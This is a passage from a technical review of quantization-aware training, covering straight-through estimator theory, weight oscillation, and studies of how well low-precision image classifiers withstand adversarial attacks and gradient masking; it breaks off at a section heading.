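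At step 5 of the table, for instance, the weight is 0.51. The full-precision term alone would raise it by 0.024, but the rounding term lowers it by 0.049, so it falls by 0.025, back below the threshold.

During QAT, the rounding term collects latent weights at the thresholds, where the rounding error is largest, instead of bringing them close to the grid, where rounding would change them little. Real networks show the same clustering. Wenshøj and colleagues found it in the first layer of a ResNet-18 trained with 3-bit weights, and Nagel and colleagues found it in a 3-bit MobileNetV2 that had apparently finished training.

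The split is this clean only for a single weight. In a linear layer with several weights, each weight's gradient also contains the rounding errors of the others, which average out only if the inputs are uncorrelated. For two weights in successive layers, f(x) = w₂w₁x, Wenshøj and colleagues found that the part containing y no longer cancels, so the gradient for w₁ includes xy(w₂ − q(w₂)), which comes from the rounding error of w₂. In a deep network, oscillation is therefore only one of the STE's effects.

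### Oscillation as damage

Nagel and colleagues treat oscillation as a problem to fix, and identify two ways it lowers accuracy. One involves batch normalization layers, which rescale their inputs using the mean and variance of those inputs. During training, these layers keep running averages of both for use at test time. When an oscillating weight jumps by a whole quantization step, the outputs of its layer shift abruptly, so the running averages mix statistics from slightly different networks.

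The damage is greatest where each output depends on only a few weights, as in the depthwise layers of MobileNets, which filter each channel separately. The jumps then have little chance to average out. With 3-bit weights, the team measured a divergence between the recorded and actual output statistics of 55 in the worst channel of one MobileNetV2 depthwise layer, and of at most 0.013 in the ResNet18 layers they examined. Recomputing the statistics on a small set of data after training raised MobileNetV2's ImageNet accuracy from 64.97% to 69.50%, and ResNet18's by less than 0.1 percentage points.

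Comparisons of robustness should include a short recalibration, which can remove a loss of several points in a low-precision MobileNet. Without it, researchers would attribute that loss to rounding.

Oscillation also leaves the final values of some weights to chance. In the 3-bit MobileNetV2, about 5% of the weights were still oscillating when training ended. The team randomly set each of these weights to one of the two values it had been oscillating between, with probabilities proportional to the time it had spent at each. The resulting networks had almost the same training loss on average as the original (1.3547 against 1.3566), and some did better. Optimising the choice between the two values instead reduced the loss to 1.3070 and raised accuracy from 69.50% to 70.12%.

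The paper proposes two remedies. Dampening penalizes the distance between each latent weight and its rounded value, which counteracts the push towards the thresholds. Freezing tracks how often each weight oscillates. Once the frequency passes a limit, it fixes the weight at the value it has taken most often. In the one-weight model, freezing would fix the weight at 1, the better of the two values. With recomputed statistics, dampening raised the 3-bit MobileNetV2 to 70.37% and freezing to 70.33%.

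Both remedies worked best when they started weakly and grew stronger during training. Strong dampening from the start left only 0.01% of weights oscillating, but accuracy fell to 68.57%, below that of the untreated network. Weights evidently need some freedom to move between grid values early in training.

### Oscillation as the source of QAT's benefit

Wenshøj and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion and call oscillation the driving mechanism behind QAT. To test this, they trained networks with an ordinary, unrounded forward pass and added only the push towards the thresholds. The added penalty is

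(λ/2) · Σ_layers (1/n) · Σ_weights ( q(w)² − w² )

where n is the number of weights in the layer and λ sets the strength. Under the STE, its gradient for each weight is (λ/n)(q(w) − w), the same form as the rounding term in the one-weight model. If networks trained with this penalty, a method the paper calls OsciQuant, tolerate rounding as well as QAT networks do, then oscillation is sufficient for QAT's benefit.

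The team fine-tuned two ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer called Tiny ViT. They then rounded the weights to several bit-widths, including some the networks had not trained for. Activations stayed in full precision. The "unrounded" column gives each network's accuracy when it uses the latent weights without rounding.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Unrounded | 3 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits |
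|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 88.5 | 10.3 | 35.6 | 88.5 |
| ResNet-18, QAT at 3 bits | 16.9 | 85.7 | 17.4 | 16.6 |
| ResNet-18, OsciQuant at 3 bits | 87.9 | 84.9 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| ResNet-18, QAT at 4 bits | 87.8 | 82.1 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-18, OsciQuant at 4 bits | 87.9 | 85.6 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ViT, ordinary training | 96.1 | 11.6 | 21.6 | 96.0 |
| Tiny ViT, QAT at 3 bits | 86.9 | 88.1 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
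| Tiny ViT, OsciQuant at 3 bits | 96.5 | 88.7 | 95.4 | 96.5 |
| Tiny ViT, QAT at 4 bits | 95.1 | 59.9 | 95.0 | 95.1 |
| Tiny ViT, OsciQuant at 4 bits | 96.5 | 70.2 | 94.8 | 96.6 |

OsciQuant roughly matched QAT at the bit-width used in training and did as well or better at higher bit-widths. The extreme case was ResNet-18 trained with 3-bit QAT, whose accuracy fell from 86% to about 17% when its weights were given more precision. The network had come to depend on its particular rounding errors. Tiny ViT trained with QAT was less brittle, and the paper reports that its accuracy at other bit-widths improved as training went on.

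Oscillation alone was not enough to match QAT at ternary precision, where each weight has only three possible values. QAT reached 77.0% on ResNet-18 and 73.5% on Tiny ViT, whereas OsciQuant reached 44.6% and 13.5%, so QAT's results at that precision must depend on something besides oscillation.

Even at 3 and 4 bits, differences in when training stopped make the comparison less clean than it appears in the table. OsciQuant training stopped according to validation accuracy after rounding. For the 3-bit Tiny ViT, that accuracy swung between about 90% and 10% during training, so picking a good moment to stop contributed to the result. The ordinary networks stopped according to their unrounded accuracy, and on ResNet-18 they trained for an average of 4 epochs, compared with 27 for 3-bit OsciQuant. When ResNet-18 was trained from scratch, the ordinary network ran for 24 epochs and had 77.8% accuracy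 after rounding to 3 bits. QAT reached 82.5% and OsciQuant 81.8%, so their advantage was much smaller.

The claim that oscillation is also necessary has weaker support because it relies on earlier findings that freezing or dampening weights too soon lowers accuracy. A frozen weight cannot move, so those experiments do not separate the effects of oscillation from those of ordinary learning. The most plausible reading of both papers is that movement across thresholds helps early in training, and that oscillation at the end lowers accuracy at the target bit-width. Neither paper includes tests on adversarial or corrupted inputs.

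Running the latent weights without rounding after QAT can help separate the effects of rounding from those of the STE, but the cross-bit results limit where this works. It works at 4 bits, where both networks kept almost the same clean accuracy unrounded. The unrounded 3-bit ResNet-18 is barely better than guessing, so its accuracy under attack would not be a meaningful measure of robustness. Part of that collapse may come from batch normalization statistics collected with rounded weights, so it would be better to recompute them before running this experiment.

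### Training the step size as well

So far the grid has been fixed, but many QAT methods also train the step size, and they need the STE for that too. The most common is learned step size quantization (LSQ), which Esser and colleagues introduced in 2020. For a weight inside the clipping range, the rounded value is s·round(w/s). Applying the product rule and treating rounding as the identity gives

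∂ŵ/∂s = round(w/s) − w/s

A weight above the top of the range has the rounded value s·(2^(b−1) − 1), so its derivative with respect to s is 2^(b−1) − 1. For a weight below the bottom of the range, the derivative is −2^(b−1). The training program multiplies each derivative by the loss gradient for that rounded weight and sums the results over the layer.

On a 4-bit grid with step size s = 0.1, a weight of 0.337 rounds to 3 steps. The STE derivative with respect to s is 3 − 3.37 = −0.37. The actual derivative is 3, which has the opposite sign, because the rounded value is 3s as long as the integer stays at 3. The STE leaves out how the grid value moves with s and keeps only the rounding error, which changes sign when the weight crosses a grid value.

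For a clipped weight, the STE derivative with respect to the step size s is exact. A weight of 0.93 on the same grid becomes 7s, so its derivative is 7. If raising this weight would lower the loss, its contribution to the gradient increases the step size. Once s passes about 0.133, the weight lies inside the range and receives its own gradient again. A clipped weight can affect the step size at least fourteen times as strongly as any weight inside the range, whose derivative never exceeds one half. The resulting conflicts between step-size gradients affect accuracy on new domains.

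PACT, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the clipping limit α for activations instead. It clips each activation to the range from 0 to α and then rounds it. With the STE applied only to the rounding, the derivative with respect to α is 1 for activations at or above α and 0 for the rest. Only clipped activations therefore contribute to the gradient for α, whereas the LSQ gradient also depends on rounding error inside the range. Nagel and colleagues list published W4A4 accuracies for MobileNetV2 of 69.5% with LSQ and 61.4% with PACT. The results come from papers with different training recipes, so the gap can't be attributed to the gradients alone.

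The range also affects training. In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025) analysed linear regression with quantized weights and inputs. In their model, the error stays on a plateau and then drops sharply. With 3-bit weights, a small range made learning slower and the final error higher, while moderate to large ranges made the drop come earlier. They take this as a reason to train the range rather than keep it fixed.

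### Whether a better estimator helps

If gradient mismatch were the main problem with QAT, an estimator that resembled rounding more closely should produce better networks. Researchers have proposed many such estimators. Most replace the constant derivative of 1 with a curve that varies across each rounding interval, often low near the grid value and high near the thresholds, where the rounding function jumps.

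Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) prove in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* that, under certain conditions, the choice of gradient estimator makes little difference for weights. A latent weight affects the network's output only through the interval it is in. A positive estimator changes how fast the weight crosses an interval but not its direction, so the STE can produce the same crossings if the weight's starting position and speed are adjusted to match.

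For plain gradient descent, the adjustment to the learning rate is

α = Δ / ∫ dw / g(w)

where Δ is the width of an interval, g is the custom derivative and the integral runs across one interval. (This α has nothing to do with PACT's.) Suppose, as a simplified case, that g is 0.5 over half of an interval of width 1 and 1.5 over the other half. The integral is 0.5/0.5 + 0.5/1.5, or about 1.33, so α is 0.75. A weight under a steady gradient takes a third longer to cross than it would with the STE, and lowering the STE's learning rate by a quarter has the same effect. With Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, neither adjustment is necessary.

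The result has several conditions:

- It covers estimators for weights only, not activations.
- The custom derivative must be positive, with a lower bound above zero, and must not change too abruptly. For plain gradient descent it also needs an upper bound.
- It must have the same shape in every interval.
- The learning rate must be small.

The experiments partly support the result. Schoenbauer and colleagues trained networks with 2-bit weights using the STE and a custom estimator based on the hyperbolic tangent. As a control, they changed the learning rate by 1%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 98.3% of the final quantized weights were the same with both estimators under gradient descent. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, only 68.9% were the same, compared with 75.6% for the 1% change in learning rate. Validation accuracy on ImageNet was 69.8% with the STE and 68.8% with the custom estimator.

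The custom estimator did not improve accuracy, but almost a third of ResNet50's weights ended up with different values, so the two networks may differ in robustness. However, a trivial change in learning rate also altered nearly a quarter of the weights. A difference in robustness could therefore be attributed to the estimator only if it exceeded the variation between ordinary training runs.

Nagel and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the one-weight model. Estimators that multiply the STE gradient by a positive factor can change the size of an oscillation but cannot stop it, because the update keeps its direction. Dampening adds a term that can reverse the update, so it can stop the oscillation. In published W4A4 results for MobileNetV2, LSQ with the ordinary STE reached 69.5% accuracy, while two methods with custom estimators, DSQ and EWGS, reached 64.8% and 70.3%.

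*StableQAT*, in which Chen and colleagues report better accuracy and more stable training than standard QAT at 2 to 4 bits, is a useful test of the equivalence. Its backward rule replaces the derivative of rounding with

g = [ 1 − A√2·π·cos(π(x + x_q)) ] / [ 1 + A√2·π·cos(π(x + x_q)) ]

where x is the value divided by the step size, x_q is its rounded version and A is the adjustable amplitude. At the default setting, A = 0.21, g is about 0.035 at a grid value and rises to 1 at the thresholds. It is positive, bounded and the same in every interval, so for weights it belongs to the class that Schoenbauer and colleagues cover.

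For this g, the formula gives α ≈ 0.11. Under plain gradient descent, the rule should therefore behave roughly like the STE with one-ninth the learning rate and different starting weights. If we compare the two at equal learning rates, we could mistake the benefit of slower weight movement for the benefit of a better gradient. With Adam, the theorem predicts almost no difference if the learning rate is small enough.

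That proviso matters here because the error bound for plain gradient descent contains the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest values of g, which is over 800 for this rule, so the equivalence may break down at practical learning rates. The theorem also doesn't cover activations, to which a QAT method may apply the same rule. The reported gains could therefore be genuine without contradicting the theorem. To identify their cause, one would compare the rule with an STE given the matching adjustments to its learning rate and starting weights, with activations left in full precision.

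Chen and colleagues also found that performance drops sharply as A approaches 1/(√2·π), about 0.225. At that value g reaches zero at the grid points, which violates the positivity condition and leaves any weight on a grid point without a gradient. Their Fourier analysis gives rounding itself an even higher amplitude, about 0.287, which would make g negative near the grid points, so an estimator can evidently follow rounding too closely to be useful for training.

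### What the theory guarantees

For a single training example, a network with step-like activations has no useful gradient to compare the STE with. Averaging the loss over a continuous range of inputs creates one, because a slight change in a weight moves a few more inputs across an activation threshold. The average loss therefore changes smoothly, even though the loss on each input jumps.

Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, used this fact to show when the STE goes downhill. They studied a two-layer network with activations of 0 or 1 and full-precision weights. Its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, its labels come from another network of the same form, and the supply of data is unlimited. For an STE that uses the derivative of ReLU (the function that sets negative values to zero), the inner product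 between the average STE gradient and the true gradient for the first-layer weights w is

sin θ · (v·v*)² / ( 2(2π)^(3/2) ‖w‖ )

Here θ is the angle between the learned and correct first-layer weights, and v and v* are the learned and correct second-layer weights. The expression is never negative, so the STE gradient never points against the true one. If the learning rate is small enough and the first-layer weights stay away from zero, the loss falls at every step and training converges to a local minimum or a saddle point. The same holds for clipped ReLU, which also stops passing gradients above an upper limit.

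The plain identity rule, with a derivative of 1 everywhere, lacks this guarantee. Its gradient does not shrink to zero near some local minima, so training moves away from them. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20 and 4-bit activations, the identity rule reached 54.2% accuracy, ReLU 86.6% and clipped ReLU 91.2%. When Yin and colleagues restarted from the 91.2% network with the identity rule and a tiny learning rate, the training loss rose within 20 epochs. Plain ReLU has no upper limit but has the same guarantee as clipped ReLU, and the two did about equally well on VGG-11 with 4-bit activations (92.0% and 92.1%). On ResNet-20 with 2-bit activations, ReLU reached only 48%, compared with 88% for clipped ReLU. How much the choice of estimator matters for activations therefore depends on the network and the bit-width. Attackers who differentiate through the same quantizers face a similar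 choice.

*Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) derives how much training data the STE needs when the weights and activations of the first layer are both binary. It assumes Gaussian inputs, a known second layer, and labels, possibly noisy, from a network of the same form. If the first layer has n inputs, a number of samples proportional to n² is enough for the average of the binary weights over training to approach the correct values, and rounding that average recovers them exactly. The proof requires a number proportional to n⁴ for the current weights to keep returning to the correct values.

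With noisy labels, the current weights also keep leaving the correct solution, with a probability of roughly one half or more over the choice of data. The one-weight model oscillates in the same way, and in both cases rounding the average gives the better value. Jeong and colleagues consider this movement useful because it keeps training from stalling. They also report that the STE failed on general non-Gaussian data and that normalising the data improved its performance.

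The linear model of Ichikawa and colleagues gives the cost of the oscillation. They assume Gaussian inputs, a very large number of weights and a single use of each training example, and they approximate part of the weight distribution as Gaussian. For a very small learning rate, quantizing the weights raises the final error by an amount proportional to

Δ² · p(1 − p)

where Δ is the step size and p is the position of the best weight value between two neighbouring grid values, from 0 to 1. For the one-weight model, p is 0.75 and the formula gives 0.1875, the average squared error found earlier. The term vanishes only when the best value lies on the grid.

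*Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) drops the Gaussian assumption and needs only inputs of bounded length. The network has binary activations, a fixed output layer, enough units, and first-layer weights that start at zero. It trains with the identity rule on a hinge loss, which penalizes answers that are wrong or not confident enough. Under these conditions, every unit's weights stay proportional to one shared vector u, so the network classifies exactly as a linear model would, and STE training becomes the perceptron algorithm.

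From this, Ying derives that the excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples, if training runs for about n² steps. The risk is the average of max(0, −y·uᵀx), where y is the label, 1 or −1. Setting u to zero also gives zero risk, so a low risk does not by itself mean few errors. A separate result shows that the expected error rate after one pass through the data is at most R²/(γ²n), if a linear classifier can separate the classes with margin γ and inputs have length at most R.

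These theorems concern inputs from the training distribution, and none of them bounds the loss on perturbed or shifted inputs. The "stability" in Ying's title means that replacing one training example changes the learned weights only a little. The margin assumption doesn't provide a bound for perturbed or shifted inputs either. In Ying's setting, the algorithm updates the weights only on examples that it gets wrong or that tie, so it can stop with an example barely on the correct side of the decision boundary, where a tiny perturbation would change the answer.

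Even in a linear model, low error on ordinary inputs does not determine sensitivity to attacks. One example is a model with many weights, independent inputs and a step size of 1, where the best value of every weight is 0.75. The largest change in output that a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length can cause is proportional to the root mean square of the weights. The root mean square is 0.75 in full precision, 1 if every weight settles at 1, and about 0.87 if oscillation keeps a quarter of them at 0 and the rest at 1 at any moment. Settling the weights reduces the error on ordinary inputs but makes the model more sensitive. If the best value is 0.25 instead, the weights all settle at 0, and the model ignores its input, including any perturbation. Stopping the oscillation can therefore raise or lower sensitivity, depending on where the best weights lie relative to the grid.

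## Whether low-precision networks really resist attacks better

The benchmark RobustMQ found that quantized networks withstand adversarial attacks better than their full-precision originals. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite four years earlier. Neither comparison used adversarially trained networks. The disagreement is partly due to the size of the perturbations. The attacks also need checking, because a gradient-based attack on a quantized network can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

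### RobustMQ's attacks and results

Xiao and colleagues tested four convolutional ImageNet classifiers: ResNet18, ResNet50, RegNetX600M and MobileNetV2. They quantized weights and activations to 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits with LSQ, PACT and DoReFa, a QAT method that clips activations to a fixed range from 0 to 1. Every version of an architecture started from the same full-precision network. Of the 48 combinations, 12 failed to converge, nine of them at 2 bits, leaving 36 networks to attack.

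The attacker had full (white-box) access to each network. The benchmark combines the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), three versions of PGD that measure the size of a perturbation in different ways, and AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a bundle of attacks, including a random search called Square Attack that uses no gradients. Each attack ran at three budgets, or limits on the size of the perturbation. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack. The table shows it for the smallest budgets.

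| Worst-case accuracy (%) | Full precision | 4 bits: DoReFa / PACT / LSQ | 8 bits: DoReFa / PACT / LSQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.30 | 2.86 / 4.03 / 1.78 | 1.49 / 1.50 / 1.36 |
| ResNet50 | 3.01 | 12.66 / 13.71 / 7.22 | 6.12 / 6.21 / 3.48 |
| RegNetX600M | 0.83 | 2.74 / 6.21 / 2.05 | 1.34 / 1.37 / 1.11 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.32 | failed / 6.73 / 5.39 | failed / 0.79 / 1.28 |

By this measure, 35 of the 36 quantized networks beat their full-precision counterparts, and fewer bits generally meant a larger advantage. The one exception was a 6-bit ResNet18, at 1.11%. The 2-bit DoReFa version of ResNet18 scored 5.55% in the worst case, even though it was almost nine points less accurate than the original on clean images.

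However, all these figures are very low. The most robust network in the benchmark, the 4-bit PACT version of ResNet50, still failed on 86% of images under at least one attack. At the two larger budgets, accuracy fell to almost zero in nearly every case. The smallest budget is also tiny. For attacks with a per-pixel limit, ε was 0.5 on the colour scale of 0 to 255, and an ordinary image file can't record such a change because it stores colours in whole steps.

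Worst-case accuracy, like any accuracy measured under attack, is an upper bound on true robustness, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. It is lower than the accuracy under any single attack in the set.

### Why the two findings differ

Lin and colleagues used a perturbation limit of ε = 8, sixteen times the smallest limit in RobustMQ. In their network, rounding shrank small disturbances and enlarged larger ones, so their error-amplification account would predict that quantization helps at the smaller limit and hurts at the larger one. The type of attack does not explain the disagreement, because RobustMQ's 4-bit PACT ResNet50 scored 57.76% under FGSM, the attack behind Lin and colleagues' main result, while the full-precision version scored 45.57%.

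In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) attacked ResNet-34 on ImageNet with FGSM, PGD, a momentum variant of PGD, and AutoAttack. At small ε, the 2-bit and 4-bit networks kept higher accuracy than the full-precision one, but their accuracy fell faster as ε grew.

Other differences between the two studies could matter too. Unlike Lin and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues used ImageNet, rounded the weights as well as the activations, and started QAT from an already trained network. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the size of the perturbation is only the most likely explanation.

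Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021) found the reverse pattern in a small study of weight quantization, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 100 units on handwritten digits and on a toy problem with two interlocking spirals, varied the precision of the weights from 1 to 10 bits, and attacked with FGSM. More bits gave higher accuracy under very weak attacks but lower accuracy beyond what they call the critical attack strength. On the digits, this strength was ε = 0.01 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or about 2.5 on the 255 scale.

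Their explanation is geometric. A network with precise weights can draw tight boundaries between classes, which helps on clean images but puts the boundaries close to the data. With q bits per weight and n inputs, they estimate the average distance from a data point to the nearest boundary as

ε̄ ≈ 1 / ( 2^(q + 1/2) · n^(3/2) )

Each additional bit halves the distance. The formula assumes that training cuts the input space about as finely as the weights allow, which real training does not do. For 8-bit weights and 784 pixels, it gives a distance of roughly 0.0000001, and Gorsline and colleagues acknowledge that their networks generally did much better than that. The formula therefore offers a reason why coarse weights might help but does not predict by how much.

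There is also little robustness to compare at ε = 8, where multi-step PGD left even an ordinary full-precision network with about 1% accuracy. Lin and colleagues found that quantized networks are easier to fool with a single-step attack, but a strong attack of that size defeats both kinds of network almost completely.

### Attacks need a substitute gradient

A gradient-based attack calculates how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. In a network with rounded activations, such a change almost always leaves the loss the same. Suppose an activation of 2.3 rounds to 2, and raising it past 2.5 would make the network answer wrongly. The derivative of rounding at 2.3 is zero, so the gradient at the pixels is also zero. FGSM moves each pixel by ε times the sign of its gradient, so it leaves the image unchanged. Accuracy under attack therefore equals clean accuracy, even though a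 very small change to the image may be enough to cause an error.

This is an extreme case of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences against white-box attacks, all published at a single conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

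Their remedy for steps without a useful derivative is to run the real network forwards and use a differentiable stand-in only on the way back. If a step g returns roughly its own input, the stand-in can be the identity function, which gives

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

This is the straight-through estimator, applied to the image instead of the weights. In the example, the derivative of rounding is treated as 1, so the attack can push the activation up in small steps until it passes 2.5. The forward pass has to remain exact, because Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes made the attack much less effective or useless.

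The straight-through estimator treats rounding as the identity function when computing gradients, which is a good approximation only if rounding changes little. The match is close at 8 bits but poor at 1 bit, where every activation becomes one of two values, so gradient masking should be worst at 1 bit. Clipping is also a problem because the usual estimator passes no gradient through an activation outside the clipping range, even where a larger perturbation would bring it back inside.

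An attacker doesn't need a substitute gradient for a network with rounded weights and full-precision activations, because the weights stay constant during an attack and nothing between the image and the output is rounded. Attacks on such a network can still fail for other reasons.

A poor substitute can only make the quantized network look safer than it is, because the attack fails more often. Masking therefore cannot explain why quantized networks did worse than full-precision ones at ε = 8, unless it affected the full-precision networks even more. It could well explain why quantized networks did better in RobustMQ.

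Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step one.
- An attack that makes no use of the network's gradients does better than one that has full access.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random sampling finds damaging inputs that the gradient-based attack missed.
- Raising ε does not make the attack more successful.

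They warn that these signs may not reveal every case.

### Gradient-based against gradient-free attacks

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) applied the second test to 1- to 4-bit networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The first and last layers stayed in full precision. Three of the attacks use gradients: FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM, which is PGD without a random start) and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the shortest perturbation that works. The other two only query the network. SPSA estimates a gradient by randomly changing all pixels at once, while ZOO changes one pixel at a time. FGSM, BIM and SPSA had the same per-pixel limit, about 8 on the 255 scale.

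| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%), weights and activations quantized | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89 | 79 | 87 | 88 |
| FGSM | 12 | 66 | 19 | 18 |
| BIM | 7 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| SPSA | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| ZOO | 0 | 56 | 83 | 73 |

The 1-bit network's accuracy is 66% under BIM but only 16% under SPSA, which stays within the same limit and doesn't use gradients. At least 50 points of the apparent robustness were therefore false. BIM also did no better than the one-step FGSM attack on this network, although it did better on the full-precision network. At 2 and 4 bits, BIM worked as well as it did in full precision, which suggests that the straight-through estimator is an adequate substitute for the gradient at those bit-widths, at least for this architecture.

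The ZOO row shows that a gradient-free attack can also be misled. ZOO estimates the slope for pixel i as

[ g(x + h·e_i) − g(x − h·e_i) ] / 2h

where g is the attack's objective, h is a tiny step and e_i selects the pixel. In a rounded network, the two evaluations often give exactly the same output, and the estimate is zero. If an activation happens to cross a threshold, the estimate becomes huge instead. With h = 0.0001, a jump of 0.1 in the output gives a slope of 500. With only the weights quantized, ZOO reduced accuracy to zero at every bit-width, which confirms that the rounded activations caused its failures.

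When ZOO succeeded on a quantized network, it needed much smaller perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner attack. Bernhard and colleagues take this as evidence that the straight-through gradient points in a slightly wrong direction. The smaller perturbations may be partly due to selection, since ZOO succeeded on only 17% of images at 2 bits and those were probably the easiest to attack.

### Saturated outputs and temperature scaling

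Gradients can also vanish at the end of the network. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied binary networks, in which each weight has one of two values, on CIFAR-10. A VGG-16 with binary weights and activations kept 78.01% accuracy under PGD with ε = 8, compared with 0.04% for the full-precision version. Twenty random restarts lowered the binary network's accuracy to 59.26%. More attack steps did not help against ResNet-18, and on both architectures attacks made on a full-precision network worked better than direct ones. Increasing ε made the attack more successful, so one of the five warning signs was absent even though the network was masking its gradients.

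They traced the failure largely to the softmax, which turns the network's raw class scores, or logits, into probabilities. For the usual classification loss, the gradient at the image is

(p − y)ᵀ J

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and J describes how the logits respond to the pixels. If the network is extremely confident and correct, p equals y and the gradient disappears, whatever J is.

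For example, suppose a network has two classes and the correct logit exceeds the other by 120. The wrong class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁵², which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient is also zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would be enough, but a zero gradient gives it no direction to move in. Multiplying both logits by 0.025 reduces the gap to 3 and the probability of the correct class to about 0.95. The prediction stays the same, but the gradient is no longer zero, so PGD can use it.

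Gupta and Ajanthan propose two ways to choose this multiplier, called the temperature scale. One brings the average singular value of J to 1 and keeps the correct class's probability away from 1. The other searches for the value at which the gradient is most sensitive to changes in the image. With either, PGD reduced the binary VGG-16's accuracy from 78.01% to at most 0.02%. Networks with binary weights and full-precision activations also looked robust, with 27% accuracy for ResNet-18 and 47% for VGG-16, but the scaled attack brought both to zero.

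Saturation would also help to explain the results of Bernhard and colleagues. The two attacks that succeeded against the 1-bit network, SPSA and Carlini-Wagner, both use differences between logits, whereas BIM works through the softmax. Saturation might also affect the findings of Gorsline and colleagues, because binary weights of −1 and 1 can produce large logits and FGSM was their only attack. They mention gradient masking as a possible reason why one of their activation functions appeared more robust than the others.

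Some binary networks show no gradient masking. ImageNet versions usually keep the first and last layers in full precision and add scaling factors to each layer. Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in such networks, and ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks succeeded completely. The full-precision layers alone probably do not explain this, because the 1-bit networks of Bernhard and colleagues also had them and still gave BIM misleading gradients. The scaling factors may prevent masking by keeping the logits in a range where the softmax does not saturate.

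The choice of quantizer can also cause gradient masking. In 2018, Rakin and colleagues proposed a quantizer based on the hyperbolic tangent as a defence, combined with adversarial training. Lin and colleagues reimplemented it and found severe gradient masking. The method looked good under white-box attack, but under black-box attack it was no more robust than a full-precision network, and sometimes less. The hyperbolic tangent flattens quickly, with a slope of about 0.0002 at an input of 5, so a gradient that passes through several such layers nearly disappears.

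### Whether attacks transfer between bit-widths

One black-box test is to build the attack on a full-precision network and try it on the quantized one. If the transferred attack works better than a direct one, the quantized network is masking its gradients. A failed transfer proves much less, because pixel-level attacks often transfer poorly between bit-widths anyway.

Bernhard and colleagues found weak transfer in both directions for FGSM, BIM and SPSA. They suggest that rounding may map the clean and attacked values to the same grid value, which cancels the perturbation, and that the networks' gradients may point in different directions. They measured the second effect with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It was close to 0 between networks of different bit-widths.

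Guesmi and colleagues made the same comparison for pixel attacks, which change the whole image slightly, and patch attacks, which replace a small area with a conspicuous pattern. At 2 bits, the cosine similarity between the quantized and full-precision gradients was 0.079 for the pixel attack and 0.103 for the patch attack. At 8 bits, it was 0.284 for the patch attack. They conclude that quantization disrupts the gradients of pixel attacks more, but at 2 bits the two values hardly differ.

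In *TriQDef*, a follow-up by the same team, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026) argue that cosine similarity overlooks a shared structure. They report similarities of only 0.05 to 0.06 between full-precision and low-bit gradients, but about 0.8 between histograms of edge directions in the gradient maps, which they offer as the reason patches transfer. The 0.8 needs a baseline, because histograms contain no negative numbers, and even two long lists of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The histogram similarities were also nearly the same for every pair of bit-widths, from 0.80 to 0.82, even though the ordinary cosine similarity ranged from 0.05 to 0.25.

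Patches do transfer between networks. On CIFAR-10, a 6-by-6-pixel patch made on a full-precision ResNet-20 fooled a full-precision ResNet-56 in 84% of cases, an 8-bit QAT version in 80% and a 2-bit version in 75%. Low precision therefore gave slight protection. The patch came from another architecture each time, so this comparison separates the effect of precision from that of transfer. The drop was larger for a second type of patch, which was made on a full-precision ResNet-56 and succeeded in 84% of cases on that network but only 48% on its 2-bit version.

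None of these measurements includes a control that would tie the low similarity to quantization. Two full-precision networks trained separately can also have quite different gradients. Low similarity indicates that an attacker should not rely on a copy of the network at another precision, but it is not evidence of how well the quantized network would withstand a direct attack.

Bernhard and colleagues tried to use weak transfer as a defence. Their ensemble of one full-precision network and four quantized ones answers only when enough of the networks agree. On CIFAR-10, it gave an answer for 87% of clean images. It either rejected or correctly classified 60% of the Carlini-Wagner examples made on the full-precision network, but only 44% of those made with BIM. They accept that an attacker who knew about the ensemble could defeat it. Gupta and Ajanthan recount that Tramèr and colleagues later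 broke a similar ensemble of mixed-precision networks with a small change to the loss.

### How much of RobustMQ's advantage survives

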